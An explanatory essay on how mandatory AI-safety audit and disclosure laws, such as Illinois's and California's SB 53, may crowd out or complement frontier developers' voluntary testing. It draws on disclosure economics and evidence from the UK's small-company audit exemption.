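# How mandatory regulation affects voluntary disclosure, certification and third-party audits, and what that implies for frontier AI developers

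## What mandatory and voluntary oversight are, and how one can affect the other

Companies publish information about the risks of their products and let outside bodies check it, partly because the law requires it (mandatory oversight) and partly by choice (voluntary oversight). The two affect each other. When a law starts requiring something that some companies already do, those companies may cut back what they did beyond the requirement, carry on as before, or do more. Researchers have studied this in accounting, pollution control, corporate giving and other fields, and it now matters for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

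Suppose a developer already pays outside specialists to test its models before release, for instance for whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. In July 2026 it learns that Illinois has passed a law under which, from January 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The developer could keep its testers, because they study what a model can do, while the auditor will study whether the company follows its safety rules. It could drop them, because the audit costs money, takes staff time and gives the company something to show its customers. It could also hire more of them, so that the auditor finds a well-run testing programme at the first audit. Any of these would be a sensible business decision,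 and we can't predict which one the developer will choose from the text of the law alone.

### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. US state laws identify such companies mainly by computing power. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose corporate group also had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. The Illinois law uses the same two thresholds, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety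 framework, which is a policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must explain, among other things, which capabilities would make a model dangerous, what the developer will do if a model has them, and how it uses third parties to assess the risk. SB 53 also includes a finding that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily as an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

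### Disclosure, audit and certification

Voluntary disclosure is information that a firm publishes without a legal duty. Mandatory disclosure is required by regulation. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015), a survey of research on accounting rules, defines regulation as a system in which a central authority writes the rules, monitors whether firms obey and penalises those that do not. The authority can be a government or a private standard-setter.

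A single document often contains both mandatory and voluntary disclosures. SB 53 lists what a developer must state in the transparency report that accompanies a new model, and adds that disclosures matching or exceeding industry best practice are "encouraged, but not required". A forty-page report might contain ten pages that the law requires and thirty that the company chose to write. Researchers studying how the law affected voluntary disclosure have to track those thirty pages separately.

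A third-party audit is a check of a firm's claims or conduct by an outside body, whoever chooses or pays that body. The AI field uses the term more loosely than accounting does, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes clearer definitions. It defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Frontier AI auditing, under its definition, combines the two, measures the company against relevant standards and depends on deep access to non-public information. The testers in the example carry out evaluations, and they could do so very well without ever learning whether the company's managers acted on the results.

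A compliance audit is narrower and checks only whether the firm met a stated rule or its own published policy. A company with a weak policy can therefore pass by following it. The Illinois audit is of this type, although lawyers describe its scope differently. DLA Piper, quoting the act, reports an "independent audit of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general. Both say the audit also assesses the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures and senior staff that are supposed to make the policy work in practice. This assessment has some value. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring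 them to show that their processes work as intended.

Certification is a statement by an outside body that a firm or product meets a standard. An audit report can list a dozen failings and explain each one, whereas a certificate shows only a pass. Customers can use a certificate without any expertise, but they can't tell from it how narrowly the firm passed.

The word "audit" leaves open who picks the auditor, who pays and who reads the findings, and arrangements differ a good deal.

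| Kind of check | Who chooses the outside body | Who pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing under a private contract | The developer | Varies; in the example above, the developer | The developer, and the public so far as the contract allows |
| Certification | Usually the firm that wants the certificate | Usually the same firm | Customers see the certificate; the firm sees the findings behind it |
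| Annual compliance audit in Illinois | The developer, subject to rules on independence and competence | The developer, which hires the auditor | The developer sees the full report; two state bodies and the public receive a redacted one |
| Auditing as Brundage and colleagues propose it | The company, on standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a favourable auditor | The company at first, with other payment models to be explored | Directors, executives and in some cases regulators see the full report; others see a summary or redacted version |

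Developers have the most control over an assessment when they arrange it by private contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and that outsiders rarely see the contract terms. A legal duty removes only some of this control. In Illinois the developer can no longer decide whether an audit takes place, but it still selects the auditor and can redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to the unredacted report, though the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

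### Crowding out and complementarity

Crowding out occurs when a mandatory rule reduces something that firms did, or would have done, voluntarily. If the developer in the example drops its testers because of the audit, the audit has crowded them out. Crowding out can also happen without any visible drop in activity. If the developer had planned to double its testing budget but leaves it unchanged because of the audit, the law has crowded out half of the testing that would otherwise have taken place.

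A rule complements voluntary effort when it increases the amount, quality or credibility of what firms do voluntarily. Parts of the frontier AI laws could work this way. The law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* notes that a large developer's framework must describe how it uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks, and that its report on each new model must summarise how much third parties were involved. These requirements are separate from the annual compliance audit. A developer that stopped using outside testers would have to disclose that publicly.

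When a voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory but its content stays the same, that is neither crowding out nor complementarity. If a company published a safety framework by choice in 2025 and publishes the same framework under a legal duty in 2026, it has one fewer voluntary document, but readers get the same information.

A law can also raise some outcomes while lowering others, so we consider four outcomes separately. The first is how many firms disclose information, seek certification or commission audits at all. When the law requires one of these activities, the number of firms doing it is a poor measure of voluntary effort, because it includes every covered firm that complies. A better measure is how many firms still commission outside tests or publish risk information that no law requires.

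Counting the firms that use outside testers doesn't measure how much testing each firm does. If ten developers all kept their testers but cut each contract from six weeks to two, the count would stay the same. Leuz and Wysocki warn of a related problem in accounting research, where a narrow measure of disclosure can fall because firms have substituted another kind. Similarly, if a developer spends less on testing and more on a voluntary review of its computer security, a researcher who counts only tests will record a loss even though the developer has shifted its effort elsewhere.

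Disclosures also vary in how informative they are. Leuz and Wysocki point out that most measures of disclosure capture whether a document exists but little about its quality. If a law raised the number of published frameworks from four to twelve, but lawyers at all twelve companies rewrote the text so that no outsider could ever show a breach, readers would know less even though more companies were disclosing. Conversely, a framework whose wording stays the same may deserve more trust once the state can fine the company for misdescribing its compliance. Audits vary just as widely. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the first, and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they can rule out significant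 deception by the company. Two companies could therefore both announce a completed audit and have given the public very different amounts of evidence.

The last outcome is how firms that the law doesn't cover behave. Illinois does not require a developer with $300 million in revenue to commission an audit. The developer might commission one anyway if its customers come to expect audits from every company, or it might stop paying for outside checks if customers decide that only large companies need them. In accounting, Leuz and Wysocki found very little evidence on such spillovers, although spillovers are central to the economic case for regulating disclosure.

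### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing the years before and after a law shows its effect on any of these outcomes only if nothing else was changing. Voluntary effort is usually already rising or falling when a legislature takes an interest in it.

Invented numbers show how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose developers covered by a law commissioned an average of four outside evaluations in the year before it and six in the year after, which looks like complementarity. Over the same period, similar developers that the law did not cover went from three to six. The usual way to estimate the law's effect is to subtract the second change from the first, which gives (6 − 4) − (6 − 3) = −1. If the comparison between the two groups is fair, covered developers would have reached seven evaluations without the law, so the law crowded out one evaluation per developer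 per year even though the total rose. The same method can also show a positive effect when evaluations fall. If covered developers went from six to five while the others went from five to three, the result is (5 − 6) − (3 − 5) = +1, which means that, under the same assumption, the law slowed a decline.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the uncovered firms are the control group. It assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the law. That assumption often fails, because laws tend to follow scandals, which change behaviour by themselves. Leuz and Wysocki give the example of Enron, the American energy company whose accounting scandal reduced trust in financial reports. Firms probably tried to reassure investors at about the time new rules arrived. A control group solves this problem only if its members felt the same pressure from investors but were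 not covered by the rules. In their view, more studies of the same regulation don't help much, because they tend to share the same weakness and their results will agree because of it.

An eligibility threshold can supply a better control group. If a law applies above $500 million in revenue, a company at $510 million probably resembles one at $490 million in most respects other than the duty, so a difference in their conduct is easier to attribute to the law. But firms can sometimes choose which side of the threshold they fall on. Some have delisted from stock exchanges or gone private to escape financial disclosure rules, and an AI developer could in principle keep a training run just below 10²⁶ operations. The estimate would also apply mainly to firms near the threshold, and much less to a company with many times the revenue. Staggered start dates also help researchers, since firms not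 yet covered can serve as a comparison for those already covered, provided the firms did not choose their own dates.

Companies may change their behavior before a law takes effect, which weakens all of these designs to some degree. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois's audit requirement begins. If a developer does one in 2027 on that advice, the law will have prompted a voluntary audit, and a researcher who treats 2027 as the "before" year will underestimate the law's effect. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and that OpenAI had designed it to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. The framework came out before the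 law took effect, but it is very unlikely to have been independent of the law.

A clean baseline for voluntary effort would probably have to predate 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, included annual independent audits before the governor vetoed it that year, so developers have had reason to think about compulsory audits since at least then. They may have adopted some voluntary measures in the meantime to weaken the demand for a law, which is called forestalling regulation. If so, the threat of a law produced part of the voluntary effort that the law itself might later crowd out.

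Spillovers can also leave researchers without a control group. Once uncovered firms start to copy covered ones, Leuz and Wysocki conclude, researchers need another group that the law has not affected even indirectly. Such a group seems hard to find for frontier AI. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, and the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, in effect every major frontier developer.

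## What economic models predict

Clean comparisons between regulated and unregulated firms are rare, so predictions about a new law rely heavily on theory. Economists began working on the question in the early 1980s by showing that, under certain conditions, a law requiring disclosure would change nothing because firms would already have disclosed everything voluntarily. Later models study what happens when those conditions fail. Some predict that a mandate will reduce voluntary disclosure (crowding out) and others that it will increase it (complementarity), mostly because they make different assumptions about why firms were silent.

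### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller who knows a product's quality can gain by hiding it. In his example, buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. The seller may state the number, say something vaguer such as "at least three", or say nothing. Grossman rules out lying because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the claim.

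Suppose buyers assume an unlabelled box is average and pay for 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 would earn more by labelling their boxes, so they do. Unlabelled boxes now hold between 0 and 50 apples, so buyers will pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then label theirs, the price falls again, and this continues until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it. Economists call this process unravelling. Vague labels fail in the same way. Buyers will read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Unravelling doesn't depend on competition, and Grossman's main case is a monopolist who sells to each buyer only once.

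Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave buyers with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But buyers who understand his motives can't overestimate quality on average, and since their estimates are never too low, they must be right every time. Buyers assume that anything the salesman withholds is bad, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

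Under Grossman's assumptions, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. He assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, buyers know that the seller knows it, disclosure is free, and buyers can verify what is disclosed. These assumptions are demanding, and a company that would have to pay for months of testing before it had anything to report meets few of them.

### Where unravelling stops

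Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost of disclosure, such as an auditor's fee or the harm from telling competitors something useful. Only firms with good enough news then disclose. Buyers still mark silent firms down, but they can't assume the worst, because a middling firm that finds disclosure too costly looks the same as a terrible one. Unravelling starts with the best firms and stops at the firm whose gain from disclosure just covers the cost.

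Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that firms may stay silent even when disclosure is free, provided outsiders can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and 10% of firms have no information, informed firms with quality below about 24 stay silent. When half of firms have none, the cut-off rises to about 41.

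Drug trials seem to fit this pattern. *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) cites an analysis of 400 randomly selected clinical trials, which found that 30% had not disclosed their results four years after finishing. An investor who hears nothing about a trial can't easily tell a failure from a delay.

Which disclosure rule a legislature should choose depends partly on why firms are silent. If they are silent because outsiders don't know whether they ran a test, a law can require them to say whether they did, without requiring them to publish the result. Buyers can then treat a missing result as a bad one, which gives firms with decent results a reason to publish. A very light requirement would then increase voluntary disclosure, making the two complements. Illinois's requirement that developers summarise how far third parties took part in assessing a model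 works partly this way. It would do much less to encourage disclosure by a developer that keeps quiet because disclosure is expensive.

### An illustration: a compulsory check alongside voluntary audits

An invented example shows how a compulsory check can leave buyers either better or worse informed. Suppose firms' quality, v, is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect a firm's quality to be. A firm that pays 10 for a full audit, which reveals its quality exactly, earns v − 10. A firm that stays silent earns the average quality of all silent firms.

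Let t be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between auditing and staying silent. Firms above t audit, so silent firms' quality ranges from 0 to t and averages t/2. The indifferent firm satisfies t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20, so 80% of firms audit voluntarily. We can measure how well informed buyers are by the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between price and true quality across all firms. For a group spread evenly over a range of width w, this is w²/12. Silent firms span a width of 20 and make up a fifth of all firms, so the overall error is 0.2 × 400/12, or about 6.7.

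Now a law introduces a free, compulsory check that shows buyers only whether a firm scores at least 40. Silent firms that pass now average (40 + t)/2, so the indifferent firm satisfies t − 10 = (40 + t)/2, which gives t = 60. Firms between 40 and 60 stop auditing. Before the law, a firm with a quality of 50 netted 40 by auditing and would have sold for 10 if silent. Now it sells for 50 without an audit. Among firms that fail, those between 20 and 40 still audit to distinguish themselves from those below 20. Voluntary audits fall from 80% to 60% of firms. Buyers end up less informed despite the free check, because they now face two silent groups of width 20 instead of one, which doubles the error to 13.3.

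If a full audit costs 60, the same check has the opposite effect. No firm buys an audit voluntarily, with or without the law, because even a firm of quality 100 would net only 40. Without the check, buyers pay 50 for every firm and the error is 833. The check lets buyers separate the bottom 40% of firms from the rest, which reduces the error to 233.

| Cost of a full audit | Compulsory check | Firms that audit voluntarily | Buyers' mean squared error |
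|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 80% | 6.7 |
| 10 | Pass or fail at 40 | 60% | 13.3 |
| 10 | Twenty grades, each five points wide | 0% | 2.1 |
| 60 | None | 0% | 833 |
| 60 | Pass or fail at 40 | 0% | 233 |

Whether the law helps buyers therefore depends on how much firms disclosed voluntarily before it and on how coarse the compulsory check is. In this example, the pass/fail check helps buyers only when a full audit costs more than about 33, the price at which roughly 35% of firms would have bought an audit without the law. A compulsory check with twenty grades leaves buyers better informed than they were with no law, even though it ends voluntary audits completely, because they learn nearly as much from the grade as they would from an audit. Counting only voluntary audits would wrongly rank this outcome as the worst in the table.

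Extra information can also backfire in cases beyond this numerical example. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosure is costly, the person receiving the information can be worse off if they have better information from other sources.

### Stronger enforcement

The illustration assumes that every firm obeys the law. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) models what happens when some don't. Firms whose value is below a threshold A must disclose it, following the accounting convention that companies should report bad news promptly. Firms above A may choose whether to disclose. Some firms have no information, and outsiders can't tell them from firms that are hiding something. An enforcer catches some of the firms that break the rule, and is more likely to catch a firm the further its value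 is below A. The penalty is a multiple of the amount by which the firm was overpriced.

Firms then fall into four groups. The worst comply, because they are likely to be caught and would pay a large penalty. Firms just below A take their chances and stay silent illegally. Firms somewhat above A stay silent legally, and the best disclose voluntarily. Firms comply if their value is below

A × (1 − 1/((1 + ρ)q)),

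where q is the intensity of enforcement, which scales the chance of detection, and ρ is the size of the penalty relative to the overpricing. If the penalty equals the overpricing (ρ = 1), raising q from 0.75 to 1 moves this cut-off from a third of A to half of A. Franke and Simons also find that extra detection does more for compliance than larger penalties do.

Stronger enforcement reduces voluntary disclosure for the same reason the pass/fail check does. It removes bad firms from the silent group, so silence looks less suspicious and good firms have less reason to disclose. If value in the model runs from 0 to 100, A is 20 and 10% of firms have no information, about 68% of firms disclose voluntarily when there is no rule. With the rule, about 63% do at q = 0.75 and about 61% at q = 1. The share of firms that comply with the duty rises from 6% to 9% as q goes from 0.75 to 1.

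But Franke and Simons add that average mispricing falls as enforcement gets stronger. With the numbers above, the average gap between a firm's price and its value narrows from 4.8 to 4.6 points. Buyers judge fairly good firms somewhat less precisely but make fewer large mistakes about bad ones. People who worry mainly about dangerous firms might consider that tradeoff worthwhile.

The paper also reports, from a numerical version of the model, that fewer firms' values are public overall after enforcement. This result deserves more caution because the appendix formula for firms that remain hidden seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies the undetected rule-breakers by an extra fraction that the paper's price formula doesn't include. Without that fraction, the hidden share in the example above falls slightly as q rises, from 28.2% to 27.6%. The drop in voluntary disclosure and the improvement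 in pricing don't depend on the appendix formula.

### When public information increases voluntary disclosure

Banerjee and colleagues reach a different conclusion because each investor in their model has done some private research, whereas investors in most disclosure models know only what the firm or the law tells them. The share price reflects what investors have collectively found out, but only partly, because some people trade for unrelated reasons.

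A manager with good news that is expensive to disclose can stay silent and let the share price reflect some of it through investors' own research. If regulation then makes more information public, investors rely less on their own research, and the silent firm's share price reflects her good news less closely. This makes silence less attractive, so she may pay to disclose. Banerjee and colleagues show that this effect can outweigh the usual crowding out of voluntary disclosure when disclosure is expensive and investors' private information is precise.

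Better public information can also increase voluntary disclosure in a model where disclosure is free but investors don't know whether the manager is informed. A silent firm might turn out to be excellent, so betting against its shares is risky, which can push the price above what the firm is worth. Better public information reduces this risk and the overpricing, so managers gain less from staying silent. This holds only when investors' own information isn't too precise and the precision of the public information is within a certain range.

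The model predicts crowding out when disclosure is cheap and managers almost certainly have the information. This agrees with the illustration, where the check did harm when audits were cheap and common. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these conditions could explain why some studies find that firms disclose more when public information gets worse, while others find the opposite. It's less clear how far the mechanism extends beyond stock markets, because it depends on a price that reflects outsiders' own research. Independent researchers who test AI models after release play a somewhat similar role, but their findings don't automatically reward a developer that kept quiet about good results.

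### When less voluntary disclosure is a gain

Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue (2021) argue in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure* that firms may disclose too much voluntarily, and that a well-designed mandate should replace some of that disclosure. The discussion above, by contrast, treats a fall in voluntary disclosure as a loss unless something else makes up for it. In their efficient policy, firms whose news is worse than a lower threshold must disclose it, firms whose news is better than an upper threshold choose to, and firms in between stay silent. Because the law makes the worst firms disclose, those in the middle no longer need to spend money proving that they aren't among them.

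The same saving appears in the illustration. Buyers pay 50 on average with or without the check, because their estimates are right on average in both cases. When an audit costs 10, firms spend an average of 8 each on proving their quality without the check and 6 with it. Proving quality only moves money from one firm to another. If the information has no use except to set prices, the check therefore makes firms better off by 2 on average, leaving aside the cost of the check itself, even though buyers' error doubles.

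That condition is rarely met when the information concerns safety. Hospitals use safety information to choose software, and governments use it to decide whether to restrict a product. A mistake can hurt people who had no part in the sale. Bertomeu and colleagues also analyze cases where information does improve decisions, including whether to invest and whether to close a failing business. The case for fewer voluntary checks looks considerably weaker for safety audits than for company accounts.

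A mandate can change what firms do as well as what they disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mandatory vs. Voluntary ESG Disclosure, Efficiency, and Real Effects* summarises a model by the economists Cyrus Aghamolla and Byeong-Je An, in which a manager chooses between a clean project and a dirtier, more profitable one. Investors can't see the choice directly. If the law requires disclosure of environmental and social performance but not of expected profits, the manager chooses the clean project more often, sometimes when shareholders as a whole would have preferred the other. Shareholders are better off with the mandate when enough of them care about social performance, and with voluntary disclosure when few do. This comparison doesn't settle which regime is better for everyone else. The model does suggest that firms will shift effort towards whatever the law makes them report, which could be a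 benefit or a problem depending on what the law leaves out.

### Motivation crowding

In the models so far, firms disclose because it is profitable. But some people do useful things because they think they ought to, and researchers have separately studied whether payments and penalties weaken that motive. Richard Titmuss, a British social policy scholar, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would discourage donation and lower the blood's quality. He relied largely on comparing countries such as Britain, where donors were unpaid, and the United States, where many were paid, which can't isolate the effect of payment. Bruno Frey and Reto Jegen reviewed later evidence in *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2001) and concluded that the effect is real, but that its direction varies. Outside intervention tends to weaken people's own motivation when they see it as controlling,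 and can strengthen it when they see it as supportive. Even a penalty that weakens this motivation may improve behaviour overall, because people still have an incentive to avoid the penalty.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known experiment, which took place at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late to collect their children, a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing. At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled over the following weeks, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

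Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had treated the teacher's patience as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Parents also hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and they may have learned from the fine that it would cost them 10 shekels. Similarly, a company that has been guessing how much testing a responsible developer should do may learn from a statute that the answer is one audit a year.

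It is uncertain how far the result carries over to companies. In a company, only the employees have a conscience that a law could crowd out. If a research team tests products out of conviction, and a new law moves the work to a compliance department that tests only what the statute lists, the company could lose effort much as the day-care centres did. The law might equally strengthen the team's case for a larger budget, which would be crowding in. Companies also have owners who watch costs, lawyers who calculate penalties, and competitors, so ordinary incentives probably influence them more than they influence parents. India's rule on corporate giving provides more direct evidence, since it applied to firms.

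The theory therefore predicts that firms' reactions will depend on why they volunteered. A firm that ran audits only to impress customers has no moral motive to lose. A firm that wanted to forestall regulation, as some participants in US environmental programmes may have done, loses its reason to volunteer once the law passes, whatever its employees feel. The day-care result also suggests a risk for legislatures that plan to experiment, because repealing a rule may not restore a norm that the rule weakened.

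### Why a rule might increase voluntary effort

One argument for compulsory audits is that their results are a public good, meaning that many people can use them at once and the provider can't easily keep them from those who haven't paid. When one company is audited, its competitors can learn which practices fail, regulators can learn where to look, and people who live with the risk but never buy the product can learn about the danger. The company pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. If an audit costs 10 and is worth 6 to the company and 8 to everyone else, the company won't buy it, although it is worth 14 in total.

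By itself, this justifies compulsory audits but doesn't show that they increase voluntary ones. They could do so by expanding the supply of auditing. Someone has to train auditors, develop methods and agree on what counts as a failure, and no single company has much reason to pay for work that its competitors will also use. A legal duty creates steady demand, which could make additional checks cheaper. In the illustration, if the pass/fail check at 40 also cuts the cost of a full audit from 10 to 5, voluntary audits return to 80% of firms and buyers' error falls to 1.7, compared with 6.7 before the law. If the cost drops below 5, more firms audit voluntarily than before the law. In the early years, however, audits could become more expensive and voluntary ones less common, because every covered company wants the same few experts.

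Common formats could also help by making companies easier to compare. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. If ten companies each publish their five best results out of fifty, they may have no test in common, and readers can't rank them. If a law requires the same core results from everyone, readers can compare companies on those and use them as a baseline for judging anything extra. A company can then stand out by reporting more than its competitors. Whether this encourages more disclosure depends on what the core set covers. If it's nearly complete, extra results add little, and if it omits the most important risks, readers may assume that a company with good required results is safe.

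The argument based on penalties for false statements may be the strongest of these, because unravelling depends on honest disclosure. When buyers can't verify a claim, a seller can sometimes back it with money, as in Grossman's example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss. Such a contract is hard to write for a rare catastrophe, which may never occur and could cost more than the company is worth. A legal penalty can partly substitute for one. If a false safety claim earns a company 20 and the state detects one false claim in four, any penalty above 80 makes lying unprofitable. Buyers can then believe voluntary claims, which gives safer companies a reason to make them. Kartik and colleagues find a related pattern when several parties each hold information. Under some conditions, one party's disclosure encourages others to disclose when hiding or falsifying information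 is costly, but discourages them when disclosure itself is costly.

The same penalties can also make honest companies cautious. Banerjee and colleagues note that US accounting standard-setters count litigation among the costs of voluntary disclosure. A company that publishes a careful forecast may have to defend it in court if it turns out to be wrong, a risk it can avoid by publishing nothing. In the illustration without a compulsory check, if the risk of a lawsuit raises the full cost of an audit from 10 to 15, the cut-off moves from 20 to 30 and the share of firms that choose an audit falls from 80% to 70%. A law that penalises deliberate deception but protects honest mistakes would reduce this effect, provided that courts can tell the two apart.

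## Company audits and accounts

If a voluntary audit works as a signal, a law that requires every company to have one should hide which companies would have chosen it anyway. The UK government created a good opportunity to test this in 2004, when it removed an audit requirement that had applied to thousands of small companies for decades. The resulting evidence shows what signal had been lost while audits were compulsory, and how many audits companies had bought only because they had to. It comes from removing a requirement, whereas a new AI law would add one.

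### How the UK made audits optional

A company's auditor is an outside accountant who checks whether its financial statements are accurate enough for lenders and shareholders to rely on. British businesses paid for such checks long before any law required them. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, 2013) cites evidence of voluntary audits as early as the fourteenth century and describes an 1844 statute as writing common practice into law. It also cites a study of 165 American companies in 1926, before federal law required audits, which found that 79% of those on the New York Stock Exchange and 48% of those traded over the counter were already audited.

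Between 1967 and 1994, every private company in the UK had to have an audit. The government then exempted very small companies, with sales of up to £90,000, and later raised the limit in stages. After the largest increase, which took effect on 30 January 2004, a private company could drop its audit if it met two of three conditions: sales of no more than £5.6 million, assets of no more than £2.8 million, and no more than 50 employees. It still had to file its accounts publicly, so lenders and researchers could see whether it had kept its audit.

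Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used the change to study what lenders could not learn while audits were mandatory. They examined 5,139 small private companies that had to have an audit in 2003 but could choose in 2004. In 2004, 3,440 of them (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it. They then looked at how each group's credit ratings changed. A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a company is to pay its debts, and it affects how much credit banks and suppliers will offer.

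### Separating the signal from the assurance

An audit can improve a company's credit rating in two ways. It gives lenders more reason to trust the accounts, which accountants call assurance. Lenders can also learn something about the company's managers from their decision to buy an audit, which serves as a signal. Most comparisons of audited and unaudited companies do not separate these effects. Dedman and colleagues describe a large South Korean study, covering 16 years, in which private companies that chose an audit paid lower interest rates than similar companies without one. Those companies may have paid less because their accounts were more reliable, because careful managers tend to choose audits, or for both reasons.

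The 3,440 UK companies that kept their audit make it possible to separate these explanations. They were audited in both 2003 and 2004, so lenders had the same assurance about their accounts, but in 2004 lenders could also see that these companies wanted an audit. The companies' ratings improved, and according to ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article Lennox wrote for accountants in Singapore, the improvement remained after he and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. The 1,699 companies that dropped the audit suffered significant downgrades, but those downgrades reflect both a bad signal and a loss of assurance.

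An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that in 2003 lenders put every company's risk of default at 3% because they couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones. In 2004 two-thirds of companies keep the audit, and lenders lower their estimate for this group to 2%. If 3% was right on average, the other third must have an average risk of 5%, since two-thirds of 2% plus one-third of 5% is 3%. If lenders put that third at 6%, the extra point reflects lost assurance, because they have less confidence in unaudited accounts. The other changes, a fall of one point for the first group and a rise of two points for the second, come from the signal that companies send by keeping or dropping the audit.

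The main difficulty with Lennox and Pittman's result is that credit ratings may have been rising anyway. Elisabeth Dedman and Asad Kausar's *The Impact of Voluntary Audit on Credit Ratings* (2012) found that the average credit score of larger private companies, which still had to have an audit, also rose between 2003 and 2004. So some of the improvement among companies that kept the audit probably had nothing to do with signalling, and Lennox and Pittman's estimate depends on how well their controls removed it. But a general rise can't explain why ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit. The ratings also reflect what agencies believed about these companies, and the agencies could have overestimated how much the choice to keep or drop the audit revealed.

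Lennox and Pittman also found that in 2003, when audits were still compulsory, companies that would later keep the audit paid an average of £5,680 for it, while those that would drop it paid £4,270. The second group probably paid less partly because its businesses were simpler, but the gap remained highly significant after controls for company size, audit firm and other influences on fees. Lennox concludes that companies that didn't want an audit had kept its cost as low as they could. If higher fees buy more thorough work, as Dedman and colleagues and other researchers tend to assume, the compulsory audits differed in quality even though every company met the same legal requirement.

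### What the signal was worth

A better rating matters to a company mainly if it helps it borrow and grow. Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) studied this in *Real effects of the audit choice*, using a natural experiment in which outside financiers could observe whether a company had chosen to be audited. Companies that chose an audit significantly increased their debt and investment, and their operating performance improved. They also became quicker to invest when good opportunities arose. The effects were stronger for companies that had been short of finance and weaker for those that had other ways to reassure lenders, as we would expect if the audit choice gave lenders information they lacked.

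This evidence suggests that compulsory audits had harmed good companies beyond the fees they paid. A creditworthy company with little collateral couldn't distinguish itself by having an audit, because its weaker competitors all had one too. It is less clear how much the economy gained from the change. Lenders may have moved some of their money from unaudited companies to audited ones, in which case total investment rose by less than investment by audited companies did.

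Dedman and Kausar's study supports the link between voluntary audits and credit. Companies that kept the audit had significantly higher credit scores than those that dropped it, even though they reported lower profits. The companies that dropped the audit also reported less conservatively. Conservative reporting means recording likely losses promptly but waiting for good evidence before recording gains, so the accounts are less likely to make a company look better than it is. This difference could explain why the companies without an audit had higher profits but lower scores.

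That explanation is probably incomplete. In the later study, Dedman and colleagues compared profits in 2003, when all of the companies still had an audit. Those that went without one in 2004–2006 were already more profitable, as the table shows, so some of the difference in profits existed before any of them could relax their accounting.

| Average for each group | Years with a voluntary audit | Years without an audit |
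|---|---|---|
| Profit in 2003, as a share of assets | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| Debt, as a share of assets | 21.7% | 20.9% |
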